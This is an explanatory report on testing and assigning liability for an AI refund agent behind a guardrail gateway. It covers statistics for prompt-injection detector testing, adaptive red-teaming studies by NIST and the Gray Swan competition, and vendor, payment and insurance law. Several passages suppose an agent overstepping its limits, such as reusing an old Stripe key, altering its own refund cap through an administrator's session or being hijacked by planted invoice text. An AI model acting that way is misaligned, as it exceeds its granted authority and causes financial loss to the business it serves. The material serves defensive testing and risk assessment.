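300 trials without a miss support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. One miss in 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and the tester would need about 475 trials with only one miss to bring it back to 1%. The deployer should choose the number of trials beforehand, because a tester who keeps adding trials until the result looks good will get a misleading bound.

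The trials also have to be independent. If a detector always gives the same answer to the same text, sending that text 300 times amounts to one trial. Thirty attacks, each sent in ten slightly different wordings, are closer to 30 trials than 300.

Even a low miss rate gives an attacker a good chance if he can keep trying. At a miss rate of 1%, the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts gets through is

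1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

At 0.1%, it is about 10%. A deployer who wants that level of protection against 100 attempts therefore needs about 3,000 clean trials.

A missed attack doesn't necessarily move money, because the model may not follow it or a fixed rule may block the refund. If the detector misses 5% of attacks and the model follows 2% of those, one attack in 1,000 succeeds. But the attacks most likely to get past a detector may also be the ones the model is most likely to follow, so the tester should measure how often money moves instead of multiplying rates measured separately.

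### Attackers who learn

Both calculations understate the risk from a real attacker. The 3/n bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, but an attacker can try something the tester didn't think of. The 63% figure holds only if his hundredth attempt is as likely to succeed as his first. If he learns from his failures, and the guardrail's miss rate rises from 1% for the first 50 attempts to 5% for the next 50, his chance of at least one success is about 95%.

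*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, shows how much more often attacks can succeed when testers develop them for a specific model. NIST tested an agent that used the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. NIST and UK testers then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks for that model and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Current models resist injection far better, so the percentages are out of date, but the method is still useful. A deployer can ask its testers to develop attacks using half of its invoices and emails and measure the success rate on the other half.

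NIST also tried each of five attacks 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance, success within 25 attempts would have been almost certain, so some attacks must have been much harder than others. An average doesn't show these differences, so a deployer should report success rates for refunds, coupons and spreadsheet edits separately. A 2% success rate might be tolerable for small coupons but not for changes to suppliers' account numbers.

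A deployer can't test as thoroughly as a large group of attackers. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the public competition behind the Gray Swan benchmark, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models and found at least one successful attack on each. The competition averaged about 19,000 attempts per model, compared with 300 in the deployer's test.

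In the competition, attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. To save effort, a business with a cheaper model should ask testers to include attacks that have succeeded against more resistant ones.

### Legitimate requests and acceptance criteria

The deployer also has to measure how often the guardrail blocks legitimate requests, because a guardrail that blocks everything would never miss an attack. The same statistics apply. If 300 legitimate emails pass without a false alarm, the false alarm rate could still be almost 1%. A test with 3,000 emails would give a much tighter bound.

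These emails should resemble the deployer's own and include angry complaints, invoices with payment instructions, and questions from customers who quote a suspicious message and ask whether it's genuine. Because Civic makes customers responsible for testing with non-production data first, testers should replace names, addresses and account numbers but keep the wording and layout. They should count the legitimate refunds that never appear in Stripe and those that appear twice.

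The deployer should write down what counts as a pass before it sees the results. The right standard for a detector depends on how much a successful attack could cost. Suppose the business expects 100 hostile emails a year and 1% succeed. If other limits hold each loss to $200, the expected cost is

100 × 1% × $200 = $200 a year.

If one success could cost $16,000, the most the agent could refund over a weekend in the earlier example, the expected cost is $16,000 a year. The 300-trial test may be enough for the first business, but the second needs a stricter test or, better, a lower limit on losses. The following criteria would suit a refund agent with a firm daily limit:

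| Test | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules | No forbidden change in Stripe or the spreadsheet |
| Sequences | The total never exceeds the daily limit |
| Guardrail failure | No refund during the failure and no duplicate afterwards |
| Injection attacks | No forbidden payment or edit in 300 different attacks |
| Legitimate requests | No more than 3 of 3,000 wrongly blocked |

Three false alarms in 3,000 give an estimated rate of 0.1%, with an upper bound of about 0.26%. Whether that's acceptable depends on how quickly staff can help the affected customers.

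### Official guidance

Official guidance mostly addresses companies that develop AI, so a deployer has to adapt it. UK AISI's principles, for instance, cover safeguards against misuse of leading models. Under these principles, a developer states the requirements, describes its safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether all this is enough. UK AISI recommends that outside experts gather or review the evidence. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds an example of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A deployer could write a much shorter one for its refund agent and attach the test results to each claim.

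NIST is preparing security controls for AI agents, but they aren't ready. As of 20 October 2026, its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed the control sets for single and multiple agents as proposed, with no draft of either. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order tells US agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence".

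In October guidance, NIST and two US security agencies recommend that both people and AI systems attack the controls before deployment. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents. The agencies advise using AI attackers only where actions outside the test couldn't harm critical systems. For a deployer, that means giving an automated attacker a sandbox key and no access to live accounts.

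National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an "SI control incident" in the agencies' guidance covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take, such as an unauthorised financial transaction. The agencies treat actions caused by prompt injection as instructed. The definition would therefore cover an agent that finds an old Stripe key and uses it to issue a refund on its own initiative, but not one that issues the same refund because of a planted email. A deployer needs to test for both, since it loses the same money either way.

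OWASP, the security foundation, publishes a list of the ten most critical risks for AI agents. The list can help testers notice a class of attack missing from their tests, but it isn't a test procedure. OWASP's AI Testing Guide is closer to one, with tests for indirect prompt injection and for the limits on an agent's behaviour, according to the guide's project files.

Automated tools can run many of these attacks, but they may not detect what happens afterwards. The Cloud Security Alliance calls one such tool, PyRIT, a "force multiplier" for testers but says it can't fully replace a test of the whole agent system. A deployer would still have to match the tool's results to Stripe's records to learn whether an attack moved any money.

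### Repeating the tests after a change

A passing result applies only to the setup the deployer tested. The fixed-rule tests run from a script, so repeating them every night takes little effort. Stripe's *Test your integration* recommends a separate sandbox for automated tests, which keeps them from changing other people's test data.

The script should first compare the gateway's tool list with a saved copy. If a tool or parameter has changed, the deployer should stop the agent from using it until someone has updated the table and run the relevant tests. This would catch a renamed refund tool before the cap silently stopped applying to it.

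Testers need to rerun the injection tests whenever the model changes, even if the fixed rules haven't. They should also run them on a schedule, because a vendor may update its detector without the deployer noticing. They should keep some attacks secret from the vendor, because if the vendor adjusts its filter to catch every known test case, the results will improve even if protection against new attacks doesn't.

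Each result should include the exact request, the model version, the active rules, the gateway's reply and the record from Stripe. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop found AI incidents hard to reproduce because a system may respond differently under similar conditions. If an attack succeeds once in 50 attempts, engineers will need those details to investigate it and many repeated trials to check their fix.

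Finally, the deployer needs to test the live configuration once, because a perfect result in the sandbox doesn't show that the cap is switched on for real payments. A member of staff can buy something for $250 with a company card and request a $201 refund through the gateway, so that any money refunded returns to the company. If the refund appears in Stripe, the agent shouldn't handle customers' refunds until someone has found out why the cap didn't block it.

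## Who is accountable when a filter fails

Suppose a dealer in workshop machinery uses an agent to issue refunds for spare parts and caps refunds at $200 in Civic. A customer emails to complain about a $150 drive belt. The agent picks the customer's latest payment, $50,000 for a lathe, and requests a refund without stating an amount, so Stripe refunds the full $50,000 and the customer keeps the lathe. This assumes that Civic's cap doesn't block a request with no amount, a possibility its documentation leaves open.

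The dealer's best claim is probably against the customer. US and English law generally require people to return money they received by mistake, with some exceptions, such as when the payer owed them the money anyway. Recovery can still take years. In 2020 Citibank accidentally sent about $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, although three people had approved the transfer. Some lenders kept about $500 million, and a federal appeals court didn't rule that Citibank could recover it until 2022.

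Stripe sends refunds to the original payment method, so the dealer at least knows who has the money. But the dealer's claim against the customer is worth little if the customer has gone bankrupt or disappeared. The dealer then has to find out whether Civic, Stripe, a bank or an insurer must cover any of the loss.

### What Civic would pay

In its standard agreement, Civic promises business customers a service "consistent with generally accepted industry standards", but it doesn't promise that a guardrail will stop a forbidden call. If the service falls short of those standards, Civic must make commercially reasonable efforts to fix it. If it can't, the customer can end the agreement and get back any prepaid fees for the unused period. The customer has no other remedy for a breach of that promise, so the dealer might recover none of the $50,000.

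Even if the dealer found another legal basis for its claim, such as negligence, Civic's total liability would be limited to the fees for the twelve months before the event. The table applies that limit to the prices in Civic's *Billing & Pricing*.

| Plan | Most the dealer could recover | Share of the $50,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Builder, $25 a month | $300 | 0.6% |
| Pro, $99 a month | $1,188 | 2.4% |
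| Max, $199 a month | $2,388 | 4.8% |
| A pilot project at $15,000 | $15,000 | 30% |

These figures assume a full year of fees and no extra credits. A dealer that joined the Max plan three months before the refund could recover at most $597, and one still on the free trial could recover nothing.

Civic might owe less than the limit, because the agreement also excludes indirect loss and lost revenue. The dealer would argue that the $50,000 left its account as a direct result of the failed cap. Civic could reply that the $50,000 was lost revenue because the refund reversed a sale, or that the loss arose from the dealer's business with someone else. Civic's warranty also excludes faults caused by combining its service with other companies' software, and a gateway always works in combination with such software.

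Pursuing the claim could cost the dealer more than the $2,388 it would recover. The dealer has a year to request a call between executives and then take the dispute to three arbitrators in San Francisco. The losing side pays all the costs, including the other side's legal fees, so few businesses would risk it for a claim this small.

The agreement applies California law to disputes outside arbitration, and that law sets some limits on these clauses. A company can't use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's supreme court held that this rule also bars caps on damages for wilful injury. An ordinary software bug is neither fraud nor wilful injury. The dealer would have a stronger argument if Civic had known about the gap for months and told nobody, but it is uncertain whether that would lift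 the cap.

In its terms for personal users, Civic (2025) lifts the limit on its liability if a court finally decides that its gross negligence, fraud or wilful misconduct caused the loss. Its business agreement has no equivalent exception. The business agreement dates from September 2025 and the product terms from August 2026, so a buyer should check for later versions before relying on either.

### What the customer owes Civic

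Civic's product terms make the customer solely responsible for configuring guardrails, granting the agent no more access than it needs, monitoring two sets of logs and arranging human oversight. The customer must also review and approve any AI-generated action before "permitting it to affect your systems, data, or end users".

Taken literally, this would require the dealer to approve every refund, even one of $5. A business that lets its agent work unattended overnight therefore gives Civic a defence, although agents are useful largely because they can work unattended. Civic also tells customers in the same section that agents may act without human approval, so an arbitrator might not read the duty so strictly. Still, a deployer should get Civic's written agreement on which refunds its agent may make without approval.

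The cause of the bad refund affects who would have to answer for it.

| Why the $50,000 refund went through | Likely position under Civic's standard terms |
|---|---|
| The cap ignored a request without an amount | Disputed, because the customer also had to configure and test the cap |
| An administrator typed $200,000 instead of $200 | The customer's responsibility |
| The agent used an old Stripe key | The customer's responsibility, because the call never reached Civic |
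| The agent changed the cap through an administrator's open session | The customer's responsibility, under the terms on machine separation |
| Civic's checking service failed and let the call through | The strongest claim against Civic, but still capped |

The customer also agrees to indemnify Civic, which means covering its losses and legal costs, in cases that include misconfigured or circumvented guardrails, anything the customer's agents do, and any security incident involving a connected agent. Suppose a leasing company paid for the lathe and sues both the dealer and Civic, claiming that it should have received the refund. Civic spends $20,000 on lawyers. If the indemnity applies, the dealer owes Civic that $20,000 on top of its own $50,000 loss.

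The twelve-month limit doesn't protect the dealer, because Civic exempts the customer's indemnity from it and gives no indemnity in return. The indemnity has no exception for losses caused by Civic's own mistakes, but California courts have often refused to apply a general indemnity to the protected party's own active negligence. The dealer could rely on those decisions if the cap was defective.

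### Other vendors and payment services

These terms are fairly typical. Reworked, a trade publication, reports that major business AI providers typically limit damages to twelve months' fees and exclude consequential loss. Arcade, a company that connects agents to tools, set the same twelve-month limit in a 2025 version of its *Terms of Service*. It promised paying customers a response to severe security problems within two business hours, but promised nothing about blocking. Unlike Civic, it agreed to defend customers against some patent and copyright claims, which wouldn't help with a bad refund.

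SafePrompt, a small vendor of injection filtering, limits its liability in its *Terms of Service*. If an injection gets through, it owes no more than twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. A buyer is therefore paying for a lower chance of loss rather than for compensation when the filter fails.

The dealer would probably fare no better against Stripe. Stripe's general terms (2025) allowed it to rely on any instruction given in a user's account. They also made the user bear losses from unauthorised access unless Stripe's gross negligence, fraud or wilful misconduct caused the losses. Stripe (2026) revised its services agreement on 28 September. According to a machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *Stripe Terms of Service*, the revision makes actions started by AI agents legally binding on the user. The earlier terms probably led to the same result, because the dealer had given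 the agent access to its account.

Stripe had already taken this position in the terms for one preview product, Stripe Projects, which hold a user responsible for an agent's transactions "even if you did not authorize or review the transaction". PromptArmor's *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk* quotes similar terms from JPMorgan Chase, under which users remain responsible if an agent "exceeds the authority you gave it".

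The payment company GoCardless also treats an agent's actions as the customer's own, but its *MCP Terms and Conditions (Live Access)* require a person to confirm each action before the agent issues a refund, creates a payment or cancels a mandate. An approver who saw "$50,000, lathe" beside a complaint about a drive belt would have a good chance of noticing the mistake. If the approver confirmed the refund anyway, the customer would still bear the loss.

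### Regulated firms can't pass on their duties

A machinery dealer has few legal duties specific to its payment software. A European payment company that made the same refund would fall under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 to banks, payment companies, insurers and many other financial firms. Under Article 28, a firm that uses outside technology remains fully responsible for its own legal obligations, so the payment company couldn't excuse a breach to a regulator by blaming Civic.

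Article 30 of DORA also requires the contract to commit the vendor to helping during an incident related to its service, free of charge or at a price agreed in advance. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must include precise performance targets and extensive audit rights as well. Civic's standard terms leave detecting, responding to and fixing agent incidents entirely to the customer. A firm covered by DORA would probably need to change those terms before using the gateway.

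US bank regulators take a similar view. In June 2023 guidance, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency said that using a third party doesn't reduce a bank's duty to operate safely and obey the law. The guidance isn't binding law, but examiners use it. The agencies also suggest that banks consider whether a vendor's liability limit is proportionate to the loss the vendor could cause. A limit of $2,388 against a possible loss of $50,000 would be hard to justify on that test.

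Regulators have begun to address AI agents directly, though mostly by applying existing rules:

- The UK's Financial Conduct Authority explained in 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules for AI. It relies on existing ones, including those that hold named senior managers accountable.
- FINRA, which supervises US brokers, warned in its oversight report for 2026 that agents may act without human approval or beyond their intended authority. It suggested that firms consider guardrails, human checks and records of what each agent does.
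- The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 that cover AI agents and expect boards and senior management to oversee the risk.

None of these would require a vendor to repay the $50,000. Under them, the firm has to explain the failure to the regulator.

### The broker's version of a refund cap

US securities law has a much stricter rule for automated checks on trades. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to a stock exchange. They must have controls that reject orders above set credit or capital limits, orders of the wrong size or price, and apparent duplicates. The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with a narrow exception that lets another registered broker handle some regulatory checks. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the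 controls comply with the rule.

A broker can still use a vendor's software, provided the vendor is independent of the customers whose orders it checks and the broker controls how the software works. Applied to refunds, the rule would let the dealer use Civic's gateway but would require the dealer alone to set the limits. It would also require limits on totals and a check for duplicates, and Civic's listed Stripe rules include neither.

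Such controls failed at Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, on 1 August 2012. The firm switched on new trading software, but a technician had left old code on one of its eight servers. The new software used a setting that had once activated the old code, so that server ran the old code. It made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million.

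Knight's unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million cap, but nobody had connected the cap to a system that could stop orders. Staff relied on a screen that showed positions after the trades had taken place. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, which activated the old code there too. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the rule.

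A control can also fail by stopping only part of an error. In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and the rest went to a trading program that sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. UK regulators fined the firm about £62 million in 2024. The Financial Conduct Authority criticised the firm for having no hard block to reject the whole order and for letting the trader dismiss a pop-up warning without reading it in full.

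These cases are good precedents for designing a refund cap but weak ones for deciding who pays when it fails. Rule 15c3-5 exists partly because a broker's mistake can disrupt the whole market, whereas a mistaken refund mainly hurts one business. Knight's failure involved its own software, so the SEC didn't have to divide the blame between a customer and a vendor. No similar rule requires an ordinary shop to control its refund checks or test them every year.

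### When a bank has to return the money

The law on unauthorised payments probably won't help with the dealer's refund, because Stripe followed an instruction from the dealer's own account to reverse a card sale. If the agent had instead sent the $50,000 by wire from the dealer's bank account in the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code would apply to the transfer.

Article 4A binds a business to a payment it authorised, directly or through someone acting for it. That usually includes a payment made by an AI agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it. On that view, the agent's payment is the dealer's own, even if the program made a mistake.

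A business can be bound by a payment it never authorised if it agreed on a security procedure with its bank, the procedure was commercially reasonable, and the bank followed it in good faith. The business can still avoid the loss by proving that the payment didn't come from anyone it had entrusted with payments or anyone who got in through its own systems.

In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), a federal appeals court ruled that a Missouri company had to bear the loss when criminals used stolen login details to send $440,000 from its account. The bank had offered a procedure that required two employees to approve each wire, and the company had declined it in writing. A business that gives an agent sole control of wire transfers, after refusing a second approval, could expect its bank to make the same argument.

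Article 4A also gives a deployer a reason to set limits directly with its bank. The bank can rely on the security procedure only if it follows any written instruction from the customer that restricts payments. If the dealer had instructed its bank in writing to reject any wire above $10,000 and the bank sent $50,000 anyway, the dealer would have a much better claim. A cap in Civic gives the dealer no such claim because the bank never agreed to enforce it.

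Consumers have more protection. Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, usually limits a person's loss from a stolen card or login to $50 or $500 if she reports it promptly. However, the limits don't apply to payments made by someone she gave access to, even if he exceeds his authority, unless she has told the bank that he is no longer authorised. If she gave an AI agent access and asked it to spend $500, but it spent $50,000, a bank could argue that she must bear the whole loss.

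In the EU, the current payment services directive treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A record of a correct login doesn't necessarily prove consent. But businesses can agree to waive some of these protections, including the bank's duty to prove that they authorised the payment, so the dealer's rights would depend partly on its bank contract. EU lawmakers reached a provisional deal on new payment rules in November 2025.

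### What an injected instruction changes

In the original case, the agent simply chose the wrong payment. If a fraudster had instead planted text in an invoice that led the agent to send him $50,000, the payer would have a better argument that the payment was unauthorised, but the law isn't settled.

| Rules | The payer's argument | The bank's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation E, for US consumers | The fraudster started the transfer and had no authority | The consumer gave the agent access, and it exceeded its authority |
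| Article 4A, for US businesses | The fraudster was an outsider with no role in the company's payments | He got in through the company's own system, and the bank followed the agreed procedure |
| EU payment rules | The payer never consented to this payment | The payer gave the agent standing consent, or was grossly negligent |

The consumer's argument under Regulation E looks reasonably strong. The exception for people the consumer gave access to refers to a "person", which the regulation defines as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. But a court might treat the agent as the consumer's tool, in which case the consumer arguably made the transfer. When the customer is a US business, the bank's argument looks stronger, because Article 4A generally leaves the business with losses that started inside the business's own systems.

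The Harlow Packaging invoice involves no injection. The company authorised the payment because it meant to pay Harlow, but the account number was false. Under Article 4A, the receiving bank can generally rely on the account number if it doesn't know that the name and number refer to different people. Since October 2025, euro-area payment companies have had to compare the payee's name with the account number and warn the payer if they don't match. That check could catch the fraud, unless the company has opted out of it for batch payments.

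### Product liability and the courts

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI and software that runs on a vendor's servers. A vendor can't limit its liability under the directive by contract. At first sight, that could override Civic's twelve-month cap.

The directive wouldn't cover the $50,000, however. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or lost or corrupted data. Property and data used only for work are excluded. According to the directive's introduction, pure economic loss doesn't trigger liability by itself, so a consumer who lost savings through a faulty agent couldn't claim for them either. In either case, the victim could still bring a claim under national contract or negligence law. The European Commission also proposed a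 separate AI liability law but withdrew it in 2025.

No court appears to have decided whether a guardrail vendor must pay for a transaction that its product failed to stop. The closest decisions concern other automated mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a customer about C$812 after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision supports holding the deployer responsible to its customers. However, the case didn't involve the chatbot's supplier, and a small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts.

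*Quoine v. B2C2* (2020) suggests that a bad contract may be harder to undo than a mistaken refund. After an error on a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, automated programs traded at about 250 times the market price. The country's highest court refused to treat the trades as void for mistake. It considered what the winning side's programmer had known when he wrote the program, and found that he hadn't set out to exploit such an error. If the dealer's agent had sold the lathe for $200 to another company's agent, the dealer might also have been unable to undo the sale. A language model is much less predictable than the programs in that case, so a court could decide differently.

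### Terms worth negotiating

A small customer on a $199 plan is unlikely to get special terms. A bank or a large retailer has more bargaining power, and should put any changes in the order form, because Civic gives the order priority over its standard agreement. The agreement replaces all other proposals, so a buyer may be unable to enforce a promise made in a sales email or on a product page.

| Subject | Civic's standard terms | What the dealer could request |
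|---|---|---|
| Liability | Twelve months' fees | $250,000 for payments that an active rule should have stopped, counted as direct loss |
| Blocking | No specific promise | Every refund above the cap stops, as does any refund whose amount the gateway can't determine |
| Indemnity | No limit, and no exception for Civic's mistakes | A limit, and an exception for faults in Civic's software |
| Incident notice | No promise to report a faulty guardrail | Notice within 24 hours of finding a fault in a rule the dealer uses |
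| Logs | About 30 days | At least 13 months |
| Audit | No general right in the services agreement | Yearly test results, and access to evidence after a failure |

The blocking promise matters most, because a higher liability limit helps only if the dealer can prove that Civic broke the contract. "Generally accepted industry standards" is a vague test for a new product. A promise to stop every refund that is above $200 or has no stated amount leaves much less to dispute. The promise should also cover what happens when the check fails. An uptime promise of 99.9% wouldn't help, since the gateway could be running normally while it passes the $50,000 refund.

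Civic should keep its logs for longer than the year the dealer has to bring a claim. If the dealer discovers the refund in its quarterly accounts, Civic may already have deleted the record of the call. Even if the dealer exports its own logs, an investigation may need records that only Civic holds, such as a record of which version of the rule was running.

Civic has a reasonable argument against a much higher limit. If one customer in 100 lost $50,000 each year because of the gateway, covering those losses would cost an average of $500 per customer, or about 21% of a yearly Max subscription. A single bug could also cause 1,000 customers to lose $50,000 each on the same day. The $50 million total would be enough to bankrupt many small vendors, and their customers could then recover very little, even under a $250,000 limit.

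The dealer should therefore ask for proof of the vendor's insurance and find out whether other customers' claims would use up the same limit. It should also check whether its own policies cover this kind of loss. Crime insurance may cover theft or fraud, but the wrong refund on the lathe involved neither. Insurance for technology errors often covers claims by others but not the policyholder's own mistaken payments.

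Even when a fraudster causes the loss, cover can depend on the policy's exact wording. In *American Tooling Center v. Travelers* (2018), a manufacturer sent about $834,000 to a fraudster who had emailed false bank details for a supplier. A US appeals court required the insurer to pay under the policy's computer fraud cover. A year earlier, in *Taylor & Lieberman v. Federal Insurance*, another appeals court had denied cover to an accounting firm that sent money after receiving fraudulent emails. Neither case involved an AI agent. An insurer could argue that an agent tricked by an invoice is like the accounting firm's employee, while the dealer would compare it to a hacked computer.

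Insurers have also begun to exclude AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. Those policies mainly cover injury, property damage and some advertising claims, so the exclusions wouldn't usually affect a bad refund. A broader exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley is more relevant, because it rules out claims involving almost any use of AI and applies to policies for professional errors and company directors. Some insurers do cover AI failures. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for claims that arise when AI performs worse than expected.

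The dealer should describe the $50,000 case to its insurer and ask for a written answer on whether the policy would pay. It also has to describe its controls accurately. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy, claiming the customer had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. A dealer that tells its insurer a person approves every refund above $100 should make sure nobody later switches off the approval rule.
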